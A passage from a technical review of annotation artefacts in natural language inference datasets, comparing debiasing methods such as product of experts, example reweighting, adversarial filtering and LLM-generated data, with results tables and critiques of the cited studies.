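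Models transferred slightly better when more of the clues were removed. With 20 adversaries, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points over SNLI and the twelve other test sets, compared with 1.6 points for one adversary. The 20-adversary gain on Hard, also 1.6 points, was statistically significant. Most of the average gain comes from SPR (+13.5) and FN+ (+12.2), where accuracy is still only about 44 and 51 per cent, well below the score from always guessing the most common label. The average gain over the other eleven test sets was about 0.6 points.

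The scores in the table come from linear classifiers, which can only add up weighted numbers from the vector. Stacey and colleagues argue that if such a classifier can't recover the clues, a model that uses the same kind of classifier can't rely on them. But after they trained against ten linear adversaries, a non-linear classifier tested on the large vectors still scored 66 per cent, as much as a linear one gets from an encoder trained without adversaries. Training against non-linear adversaries lowered this only to 62 per cent. InferSent's own classifier, as Belinkov and colleagues describe it, has a hidden layer, so it may well use clues that a linear test misses.

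## Do later debiasing methods work better?

Belinkov and colleagues tried to remove the clues from the hypothesis vector. Most later researchers instead changed what the model learns from each training example. He, Zha and Wang (2019) explain why in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. A word such as "not" is part of what a sentence means, so deleting it can destroy the meaning. The link between the word and one label in the training data is what misleads the model.

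In the approach that became standard, researchers first train a weak model, which I will call the *clue model*, on input that isn't enough to do the task properly, such as the hypothesis alone. They then freeze it and train the main model alongside it, so that the main model gains little by learning what the clue model already provides. At test time they use only the main model.

### Multiplying two models' answers

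The best-known version is *product of experts*, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues applied to dataset clues at about the same time. For each label, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{p_{\text{main}}(y)\; p_{\text{clue}}(y)}{\sum_k p_{\text{main}}(k)\; p_{\text{clue}}(k)}$$

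Training minimises $-\ln \hat p(y)$ for the correct label $y$, but updates only the main model. Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third.

| Clue model's probability for the correct label | Combined probability | Loss | Push on the main model's score for that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 (no clue) | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

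The last column is the size of the gradient, which is $1 - \hat p(y)$. When the clue gives the right answer, the main model learns almost nothing from the pair. When the clue favours a wrong label, the main model would need to give the correct label a probability of about 0.99 by itself to bring the combined probability up to 0.9. When there is no clue, training is the same as usual.

He and colleagues reached this formula through *residual fitting*. They add the two models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities after conversion. The main model therefore fits whatever the clue model's scores leave unexplained.

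Clark and colleagues justify the product by splitting each example into the clue and everything else. If the two parts are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid \text{whole example}) \propto p(y \mid \text{everything else})\;\frac{p(y \mid \text{clue})}{p(y)}$$

In SNLI and MNLI the labels are about equally common, so $p(y)$ drops out. The clue model supplies one factor, and the main model supplies the other, an answer that doesn't depend on the clue.

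Clark and colleagues built a version of MNLI in which the independence assumption fails. They added a symbol to the start of each hypothesis that usually indicated the label, and another to the end that showed whether the first was reliable. The clue model saw only the first symbol. On test pairs marked unreliable, the main model gave the label suggested by the first symbol an average probability of 22.5 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent if it had ignored the symbol. During training, it had learned to offset the clue model's prediction on such pairs. The clue model's prediction was absent at test time, so the main model gave the suggested label too little probability.

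Their remedy, the *learned mixin*, raises the clue model's probability to a power that the main model sets for each example. The power went to zero on the unreliable pairs, and the suggested label got 34.5 per cent. But on other data, the main model sometimes set the power to zero and learned the clues itself. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, but had to choose its strength on the test set, so scores for that variant are too favourable.

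### Weighting the training examples

A simpler option is to weight each example according to the clue model's probability $p$ for the correct label. Suppose 100 training hypotheses contain the same give-away word, and 90 are labelled contradiction, 5 entailment and 5 neutral. If the clue model has learned exactly these proportions, three published weighting rules give very different results.

| Weight | Each contradiction | Each other pair | Contradictions' share of the total weight |
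|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| $1-p$ (Clark and colleagues' baseline) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 49% |
| $(1-p)^2$ (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9% |
| $1/p$ (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.11 | 20 | 33% |

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, prove that, under certain assumptions, weighting by $1/p$ is equivalent to training on data whose hypotheses don't predict the label. The first rule leaves the word as a weaker clue to contradiction. The squared rule, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues call debiased focal loss, makes it a clue against contradiction in this example.

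Under the $1/p$ rule, one mislabelled pair can count as much as eighteen ordinary ones, so Zhang and colleagues add a smoothing term that reduces the largest weights. Weighting by $1-p$ fails when a clue only rules out one label. In another of Clark and colleagues' tests, the clue model gave the correct label a probability of about 50 per cent on almost every pair, so the weights were nearly equal and the method did poorly.

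Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, a network that compares the two sentences word by word, on data with and without their weights. The table shows results for the smoothing settings at which a hypothesis-only model could no longer learn much from the weighted data.

| Test set | Trained on SNLI | SNLI, weighted | Trained on MNLI | MNLI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 87.0% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
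| Easy part | 93.5% | 80.7% | 84.9% | 70.6% |
| Hard part | 73.8% | 75.4% | 66.2% | 62.2% |
| SICK | 52.1% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| JOCI | 45.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 48.6% |

The losses on familiar data are to be expected, but the MNLI model also scored four points lower on the Hard examples, so it had lost some ability to compare sentences. The only large gain was on JOCI, where MNLI's clues are misleading. On SICK, the better of the two weighted models only matched always answering "neutral".

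More smoothing, which leaves some of the clues in place, worked better than removing them as thoroughly as possible. With this smoothing, the SNLI model scored 83.6 per cent on SNLI and 76.0 per cent on Hard, and it also did better on SICK and JOCI.

### Product of experts against adversaries

Stacey and colleagues compared their ensembles of adversaries with Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts, using InferSent trained on SNLI. Product of experts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on SNLI's test set and raised it by 4.2 on the Hard subset. Since about a third of the test examples are Hard, accuracy on the Easy ones must have fallen by about 8 points. Neither of Belinkov and colleagues' methods showed this pattern. An ensemble of twenty adversaries improved accuracy on Hard by less than half as much as product of experts did, but didn't reduce accuracy on SNLI.

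Stacey and colleagues found that a single adversary reduced the clues only when it was given so much weight that NLI accuracy collapsed. With twenty adversaries, accuracy held up even at the highest weights. Product of experts gained 1.2 points on average across all thirteen test sets, about half the ensemble's gain. Most of the 1.2 points came from SPR and the Hard subset, and the average gain on the ten other unfamiliar test sets was only about 0.6 points.

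The choice of clue model may explain part of the lost accuracy on familiar data. He and colleagues tried three on SNLI: a hypothesis-only BERT, a classifier using hand-picked features such as word overlap and negation, and a bag-of-words model that added up the word vectors of both sentences. These scored 61.8, 76.7 and 81.2 per cent respectively. InferSent scores only about 84 per cent on SNLI, so the bag-of-words model must capture much legitimate knowledge, and debiasing then does little to teach the main model that knowledge. He and colleagues acknowledge that a bag-of-words model's score isn't due to bias alone. They also found that debiasing reduced accuracy on familiar data more for the weaker networks, DAM and ESIM, than for BERT.

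### Recent experiments on SNLI

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports almost no cost. ELECTRA-Small scored 89.1 per cent on SNLI instead of 89.3, and its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45.0 per cent. Despite the title, the method doesn't multiply probabilities. It weights each example by

$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

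where $c$ is the clue model's highest probability for *any* label, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A hypothesis with "nobody" therefore gets a low weight whether it is a contradiction or one of the rare exceptions. In the example of 100 hypotheses, contradictions would keep 90 per cent of the weight. The word would matter less in training overall but would predict the label as well as before.

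The agreement figures should also be compared with the clue model's accuracy, because a perfect model would agree with the clue model exactly as often as the clue model is right. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7 per cent in some places and 45.8 in the results table. If all the scores come from the same test set, the higher figure can't belong with the agreement scores, because the two models would then both be right on at least $57.7 + 89.1 - 100 = 46.8$ per cent of the examples, more than the reported agreement. With the lower figure, the ordinary model agreed with the clue model only four points more often than a perfect model would, so there was little excess agreement to remove. The clue model was also weak, since the same architecture reached 61.6 per cent for Román Jaimes. Mathew describes the comparison of weighting strengths as simulated, and didn't test the model on another NLI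 dataset.

Román Jaimes (2025) changed the training data instead. For SNLI pairs containing one of the twenty strongest give-away phrases for a label, GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, a premise about a white dog jumping to catch a toy became one about the dog swimming underwater to catch it, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. Two language models, one of them GPT-5-mini, checked each result, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted.

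He then continued training ELECTRA-Small for three epochs on 14,631 original pairs, a rewritten version of each, and 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs, which he sampled afresh each epoch. The test set had 468 original validation pairs and 468 rewritten ones. *Consistency* is the share of cases in which the model gets both versions right.

| Training | SNLI validation set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 63.5% |
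| Further training without the fresh ordinary pairs | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training with them | 88.4% | 81.0% |

A hypothesis-only model scores zero on consistency because it gives both versions the same answer, so the gain is evidence that ELECTRA used the premise more on these pairs. But the test concentrates on the same kind of give-away phrases as the training data, and GPT-5-mini rewrote the premises for both. None of the rewritten pairs is neutral, so a model that learned to recognise GPT-5-mini's edits could rule out the neutral label. Testing on HANS or another dataset would show whether the improvement extends beyond these phrases, but Román Jaimes didn't do this.

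### UNMASK and the HANS scores

Ravuru and Srivastava provide the most informative recent test of product of experts because they trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, with three seeds each for BERT and RoBERTa. Their clue model's only input was which suspected clues each pair contained, and they kept only clues that their earlier tests had shown the model was using.

| Test | BERT, ordinary | BERT, product of experts | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, product of experts |
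|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HANS | 52.4% | 63.8% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Overlap, not entailed | 9.5% | 54.3% | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 1.4% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 36.4% |
| Constituent, not entailed | 5.3% | 29.0% | 40.7% | 52.0% |

BERT's MNLI score fell only from 84.6 to 83.7 per cent. Judging by the HANS averages, its accuracy on entailed pairs fell only from about 99 to 95 per cent, so it had not simply switched to answering "non-entailment". It still got most of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs wrong.

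The 45-point gain on overlap is less certain than its size suggests. The three debiased runs scored 50.9, 74.7 and 37.4 per cent. Two of these scores fall within the range of McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 ordinary BERT runs, the best of which reached 55 per cent. The smaller gains on the other two kinds of pair are more convincing because they are several times larger than the spread between runs.

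It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from teaching BERT to rely less on word overlap. In a one-seed comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava built the clue model from the ten single words most associated with a label. Such a list can't represent word overlap, yet BERT's score on the overlap pairs rose to 40.1 per cent. Perhaps any method that reduces the weight of easy examples helps on HANS, or perhaps the ordinary runs scored low by chance.

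The benefit didn't carry over to ordinary unfamiliar data. BERT scored 80.1 per cent on SNLI after standard training on MNLI and 80.2 per cent after product-of-experts training. SNLI shares some of MNLI's clues, so relying on them less helps less there.

Another method in the same study, LEACE, erases the directions in the model's internal representation that correspond to the clues. It lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points, which supports He and colleagues' argument that the clues are entangled with information needed for the task.

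### Does the designer have to know the clue?

Product of experts can only discount what the clue model captures. For HANS, Clark and colleagues gave their clue model features of the words that the two sentences share, which is the shortcut that HANS tests. Success on HANS shows that a designer can steer a model away from a known clue, but not that the model will handle a clue nobody has thought of.

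Ravuru and Srivastava use GPT-4o to guess the clues. It reads batches of MNLI examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. Their program discards duplicates and faulty code, then checks on held-out data that each remaining pattern predicts a label. This reduced 625 proposals to the ten clues they then tested, one of which is a hypothesis much longer than the premise. The procedure will miss anything that a simple line of code can't detect, such as topic or tone.

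*Just Train Twice* also avoids having to specify the artefact in advance. It trains an ordinary model, then trains again with more weight on the examples that model got wrong. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, this raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4 to 58.2 per cent but lowered RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 72.5. BERT also lost almost five points on SNLI. A stronger model's errors may be mostly ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, in which case giving them more weight would teach it little.

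With large language models, a designer can describe the cue in words. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical cases in which an early suggested diagnosis was usually right. Their training objective rewards the correct answer when the prompt includes good advice and penalises it when the prompt includes misleading advice. On test cases with a wrong suggestion, accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent with plain fine-tuning to 45.2 per cent with this objective. Adding the good advice to each training prompt without changing the objective already gave 43.7 per cent. Accuracy was 68.2 per cent when there was no suggestion, so wrong suggestions still lowered it considerably even though the designers had named the cue.

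### What remains inside a debiased model

A model can give better answers on HANS while its internal representation still encodes dataset artefacts. Researchers check for this with a *probe*, a new classifier trained on the frozen model's vectors to detect a property such as a negation word in the hypothesis. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed models trained with product of experts, debiased focal loss and a third method that softens the model's confidence on biased examples. The more strongly they debiased a model, the more easily a probe could extract the bias.

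*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the comparison on MNLI, SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Every method except the paper's own made the clues easier to extract than from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

Clark and colleagues' experiment with the two symbols suggests a possible cause. To cancel the clue model's prediction, the main model has to represent that prediction. Product of experts discourages it from repeating the clue model's answer, but not from encoding the clue.

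A probe can detect these clues in a model that doesn't use them as shortcuts. Any good NLI model has to represent whether a hypothesis contains "nobody", for example, because the word changes what the sentence means. However, the probing result rules out the claim that these methods work by removing the clues.

Ravuru and Srivastava's edited pairs are a better measure of reliance itself. After product-of-experts debiasing, removing a clue changed BERT's probabilities 52 per cent less on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points across three runs, so about half of the effect remained.

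## Can the clues be kept out of the data?

The debiasing methods above all train on data that still contain the clues. An alternative is to clean the data first, most obviously by deleting the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right. Gururangan and colleagues considered doing this with the Easy examples, but their first experiments suggested that it would not be straightforward.

Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailed. A hypothesis-only classifier answers "contradiction" to all 100 and gets 80 right, so filtering removes those 80. The word now occurs only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model trained on the remaining data can learn a new artefact, that "no" rules out contradiction.

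Deletion also removes good examples. "Animal" is a clue to entailment in SNLI, but a dog is an animal, and a model that never trains on such pairs may not learn this. Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance the clues across the labels. They suggest changing the workers' instructions to encourage more varied strategies, or running a simple model during collection to flag overused strategies. But balancing the clues requires deciding which words count as clues.

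### A test for every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, count all of them. They define a *competency problem* as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, makes any label more likely than the others:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature and $y$ is any label. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews should use this. But a competent speaker knows that the word can be sarcastic or negated and doesn't judge by it alone. If the aim is to test understanding, a model should not be able to score well by relying on the word alone. On this view, a correlation between "not" in an NLI hypothesis and a label is an artefact, just as a correlation between "cat" and a label would be.

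To explain how skewed words get into a dataset, they imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever a certain word turns up with the label that the writer doesn't associate with it, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. In the finished dataset, the word goes with its favoured label in a share of cases equal to

$$\frac{1}{2 - r}$$

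With $r = 0$ the share is one half, with $r = 0.5$ it is two thirds, and with $r = 1$ the word always goes with that label. Gardner and colleagues don't think people really write this way, only that the results look similar. The share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples from the same people will never bring it back to one half.

More data do make the skew easier to detect. For a word that occurs $n$ times and goes with a label in a share $\hat p$ of those cases, the test computes

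$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, one third for SNLI. The denominator is the amount by which the share would typically stray from $p_0$ by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some of them will look skewed by luck, so the team set a strict threshold, which works out at a $z$ of about 5.

| Share of occurrences with one label | Occurrences | z | Artefact? |
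|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.2 | not detected |
| 40% | 50 | 1.0 | not detected |
| 40% | 500 | 3.2 | not detected |
| 40% | 5,000 | 10.0 | detected |

A word with a 40 per cent share crosses the threshold at about 1,250 occurrences. A word that occurs just often enough in the full dataset would count as an artefact there but not in a quarter of it, even with the same share in both. The test therefore finds more artefacts in larger datasets, and Gardner and colleagues found far fewer in a random 24 per cent of SNLI than in all of it. The test also picks out words that would rank low by PMI. The two with the highest $z$ for neutral are "for" and "to", presumably because workers added purposes to their neutral hypotheses.

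A statistically significant skew may still be too small to affect a model, so the team tested whether models learn it. They trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI, then gave it a single word as the premise or hypothesis and left the other sentence blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The label's probability was higher with the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction, so ALBERT had clearly learned the associations. On RTE, which has about a hundredth of the data, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points with a RoBERTa model. But the top 50 words presumably include strong clues such as "sleeping", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mild ones. The team also concedes that one-word inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

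The theory also implies that having more annotators helps only where their habits differ. SNLI's workers all read the same example about two dogs, which may have made their habits more alike. Editing existing examples should help if the edits affecting each word change the label about half the time. In an edited set of yes-or-no questions, the figure for the median word was 43 per cent, and almost no words remained skewed. In an edited set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the words stayed about as skewed as before.

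### Is balance possible, or even wanted?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough, and that balancing more than that destroys the data. They begin with a tiny training set for judging reviews.

| Text | Use | Label |
|---|---|---|
| very good | training | positive |
| very bad | training | negative |
| not good | training | negative |
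| not bad | training | positive |
| not very good | test | negative |

Each training review is two words long, and each word occurs once with each label, so no single word is a clue. A model can still fit the data by memorising the pairs, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well. In this dataset that means adding a copy of every review with the opposite label, such as a negative "very good", which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset once balancing reaches combinations as long as its longest text.

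That last step is not fully justified, since nobody proposes to balance whole texts, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a good stopping point exists. For NLI, a natural candidate is to pair every hypothesis with three premises, one for each label. Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises do this for a small part of SNLI, and no hypothesis-only model can beat chance on the original and revised pairs together. VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, similarly adds a second picture with a different answer for each question. Pairing each hypothesis with three premises removes clues found in the hypothesis alone, but not the kind that Feng and colleagues built by splitting a code between the premise and the hypothesis.

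Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. Readers fill in much of what a text leaves out with default assumptions, such as that people like getting presents or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These defaults sometimes fail, but a model needs them when the context doesn't provide the answer. This is a good objection to removing everything predictable, but a weaker one to balancing hypotheses. Data in which the hypothesis alone gives no clue to the label can still teach a model to connect "Her aunt gave her a bicycle" with "She is happy", because that default links the premise to the hypothesis.

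They suggest three alternatives to balancing: training on data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, letting models decline to answer, and learning from a few examples instead of hundreds of thousands. To show why a model should be able to decline, they gave RoBERTa a review whose writer says only that a film was, to their great surprise, not what they had expected. Nobody can tell from this whether the writer liked the film. RoBERTa, which had to choose, answered "positive" with 99.99 per cent confidence. Three methods of measuring each word's influence on the answer all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three.

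Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calculates what single-word balance would take in a small artificial grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was delicious." Suppose that nine in ten positive reviews call the food good and one in ten says that it wasn't bad, while negative reviews divide in the same way between "was bad" and "wasn't good". Then the share of positive reviews among those with a word of praise is

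$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.9$$

The clues arise because people use negation less than half the time, not because of bias in any ordinary sense. For neither the adjectives nor the negation to predict the label, exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones would have to use a negation.

In the same example, "wasn't" doesn't predict the label, because it occurs in a tenth of both positive and negative reviews, but deleting it reverses a review's meaning. If these reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the verdict of any review. Eisenstein concludes that frequencies alone can't identify the harmful correlations, and that someone who knows the task has to. His disagreement with Gardner and colleagues is partly about purpose, since they want data that test competence and don't expect natural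 text to be balanced. Their test is still a good way to list correlations that might be harmful.

Joshi and colleagues call a feature *necessary* for a label to the extent that replacing it would change an example's label, and *sufficient* to the extent that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label. Two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis are neither necessary nor sufficient. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction, because without it the sentence may agree with the premise, but it is far from sufficient. Word overlap is similarly necessary for many entailments.

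Their experiments suggest that balancing works differently for the two kinds of feature. They sorted MNLI pairs into a high-overlap group, where more than 80 per cent of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, and a low-overlap group, where less than 20 per cent do. They made the labels equally common within each group, so that overlap did not predict the label. When they trained RoBERTa-large on the high-overlap group alone, it did poorly on the low-overlap group, especially on entailed pairs. When they instead divided the data by whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", a model trained on one group did about as well on the other.

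They attribute this to the different knowledge each group requires. A high-overlap entailment may require only knowing a synonym, as when "the whole week" becomes "the entire week". A low-overlap one may require a fact, such as that somebody who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. The test is severe because the model had no low-overlap training pairs, and training on a balanced mixture would surely have worked better. But it shows that balancing the labels doesn't make up for kinds of inference missing from the data.

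### Filtering until nothing is easy

A program might find clues that people can't list. *AFLite* (lightweight adversarial filtering), which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), repeatedly deletes examples whose labels a simple classifier can easily predict. Unlike earlier adversarial filtering, it doesn't need to retrain a large model at every step or start with a surplus of generated examples. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied it to SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

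1. They trained RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training set, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn every other sentence pair into a vector.
2. They split the pairs at random many times. Each time, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors in one part and had it label the other part.
3. They gave each pair a *predictability score*, the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly when it was not in their training data. A pair that 48 of 50 classifiers got right would score 0.96.
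4. They deleted a batch of the highest-scoring pairs above a threshold and returned to step 2 with the rest, until too few pairs passed the threshold or the dataset reached its target size.

The repetition deals with Gururangan and colleagues' first objection. If deleting contradictions that contain "no" turns the word into a clue against contradiction, the next round's classifiers will learn the new clue, and the pairs that carry it will score highly. The repetition doesn't deal with their second objection. The vectors represent both sentences, so a valid inference from "dog" to "animal" can be deleted as easily as an artefact.

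AFLite cut SNLI from about 550,000 pairs to 182,000. When Le Bras and colleagues trained and tested models on the filtered data, the best accuracy fell from 92 to about 62 per cent, while people still did well. The fall is less informative than it seems, because the filter kept the pairs that were hard for a RoBERTa model and the team then tested similar models on them. Their tests on unfamiliar data are more useful. The table gives averages over five seeds for RoBERTa-large, and the HANS rows cover only the non-entailed pairs.

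| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 pairs | Filtered 182,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| GLUE diagnostic set, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress test with noisy text | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Training on the filtered third of SNLI gave higher scores than training on the full set on all three parts of HANS, and training on a random third gave much lower scores than either. But the table reports HANS scores only for non-entailed pairs, where a model can gain simply by answering "entailment" less often. The filtered result on the constituent pairs also had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds. On the seven other categories the team tested, which include the last two rows of the table, filtering raised four scores and lowered three,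 all by no more than three points.

Filtered datasets also become outdated quickly. Schwartz and Stanovsky list datasets built with such filters, and stronger models largely solved them within a year or two. The best score rose from 47 to 93 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage, and from 79 to 90 per cent on WinoGrande. A stronger model could then filter the data again, but Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a perfect filter would leave a model nothing to learn from.

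### Writing against a model, and with one

AFLite can only delete examples, whereas Yixin Nie and colleagues used a model while collecting them to build Adversarial NLI (ANLI). A crowd worker gets a short passage as the premise, together with a target label, and writes a hypothesis meant to make the model answer wrongly. The worker sees the model's answer immediately and can try again if it is right. If it is wrong, other workers check the label. Collection ran for three rounds, each against a stronger model trained on more data, first BERT and then RoBERTa, and produced about 163,000 training pairs.

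A worker who writes "Nobody is outside" to contradict a caption will not fool a model that has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction, so the method discourages the habits that filled SNLI with give-away words. It also favours hypotheses whose wording suggests the wrong label, and that wording could become a new clue. Retraining the model between rounds should limit this, much as repeated filtering does in AFLite.

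ANLI is hard. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI and then on each round's own training data, and it scored 58.5, 48.3 and 50.1 per cent on the three rounds. Training first on the filtered SNLI instead raised the scores to 65.1, 49.1 and 52.8 per cent. Some of the difficulty is again by design, because workers wrote the examples in the later rounds to make RoBERTa fail.

For WANLI, Alisa Liu and colleagues divided the work between a language model and people. They used dataset cartography to map MNLI's training set by how RoBERTa learned it, and picked out ambiguous pairs. For each of these, they showed GPT-3 similar pairs with the same label and had it write a new pair on the same pattern. An automatic filter kept the new pairs that seemed likely to be ambiguous too. Crowd workers then labelled the remaining pairs, and could reword them. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs.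 MNLI is about four times as large, but training on WANLI instead raised accuracy on all eight unfamiliar test sets the team tried, including by 11 points on HANS and 9 on ANLI.

WANLI also seems to have weaker clues. In Elazar and colleagues' comparison, the best model with partial input beat the majority rate by 7 points on WANLI and by 26 on MNLI. A likely reason is that GPT-3 was given a label's pattern to follow when it wrote a pair, but workers chose the final label after reading the finished sentences and could pick a different one.

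### Language models as crowd workers

Proebsting and Poliak kept SNLI's procedure of giving writers a label and asking for a hypothesis to fit it, but replaced the crowd workers with language models. They gave SNLI's original instructions, changed slightly so that a program could read the answers, to GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and PaLM 2. Each model wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for a third of SNLI's training captions and for its evaluation captions, producing 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model.

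To check the labels, the researchers judged 300 pairs from each source. They agreed with the label on 94.3 per cent of GPT-4's pairs, about the same as the 92.7 per cent for SNLI's own crowdsourced pairs. Agreement was 89.7 per cent for Llama and 83.7 per cent for Mistral. They dropped PaLM 2, at 77.0 per cent. The models did worst on entailment, where agreement was only 73 per cent for Llama and 70 per cent for Mistral.

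Hypothesis-only classifiers did far better on the machine-written sentences. The numbers in the table are BERT accuracies from an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024).

| Classifier trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
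| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Even a Naive Bayes classifier scored 92 per cent on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 64 per cent on SNLI's, and it needed only ten words to pass 60 per cent on the models' output.

The clues are therefore stronger as well as simpler. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, 92 per cent of them in contradictions. If each use is in a different hypothesis, the word appears in about a third of the 44,543 contradictions GPT-4 wrote. "Sleeping", the most common clue to contradiction in the matching part of SNLI, appears in about 3 per cent of contradictions there. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often.

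These are the crowd workers' strategies, used by far fewer writers. Swimming in a pool contradicts most captions for the same reason that sleeping does. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, each with their own habits, whereas GPT-4 applied the same patterns to every caption. It also wrote about each caption separately, without access to its earlier sentences, so it couldn't follow the advice given to SNLI's workers to avoid repeating themselves.

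The models also copied words from their prompts. "The", "sitting" and "couch" all signal contradiction in Mistral's output, and all three appear in the prompt's example of a contradiction, which is about pets on a couch. About 81 per cent of Mistral's 38,491 uses of capitalised "The" are in contradictions. This is better evidence for priming than anything from the human data, though it shows only that a language model copies from its prompt. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, and another might have produced different clues.

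Surprisingly, the top right of the table shows that a classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 16 points higher on GPT-4's hypotheses than on human ones. This suggests that GPT-4 writes like an SNLI worker, but more predictably. GPT-4 may have been trained on SNLI. For the same caption and label, however, GPT-4's and SNLI's hypotheses had on average only a fifth of their combined vocabulary in common, and a manual review of thousands of machine-written examples found that their content differed too. Copying is therefore unlikely, but GPT-4 could still have learned its style from SNLI.

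The study also looked for stereotypes by measuring PMI between words for people and the other words in a hypothesis. Words for men were associated with suits, boxing and basketball, and words for women with baking, shopping and dresses, much as in SNLI. Such associations can also become clues to a label. For example, when the caption mentioned women, the models' contradictions often mentioned men, suits or football.

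### Does training on synthetic pairs make a model worse?

Proebsting and Poliak didn't train a full-input model on their data, but Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained one on a different kind of data in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They expected machine-written pairs to exaggerate the lexical overlap heuristic, so that further training on them would raise a model's MNLI score and lower its HANS score.

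They trained one copy of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on MNLI to write new pairs for a given label, and it produced 1.8 million. They trained other copies as classifiers on anywhere from none to all of the 391,722 available MNLI pairs. They then trained each classifier on up to 73,080 more pairs from MNLI, the synthetic data, or a deliberately biased selection of the synthetic data. In the biased selection, every entailed hypothesis consisted entirely of words from its premise, and no other hypothesis did.

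The expected pattern appeared clearly only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 pairs. With enough synthetic data, undertrained classifiers improved on MNLI about as much as they did with real data. On HANS, real MNLI data usually helped more or harmed less than synthetic data did. The biased selection drove accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs towards zero, so the experiment could detect the harm that Zhang and Pavlick were looking for. Ordinary synthetic data didn't cause that harm consistently.

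Their counts of fully overlapping pairs help to explain why.

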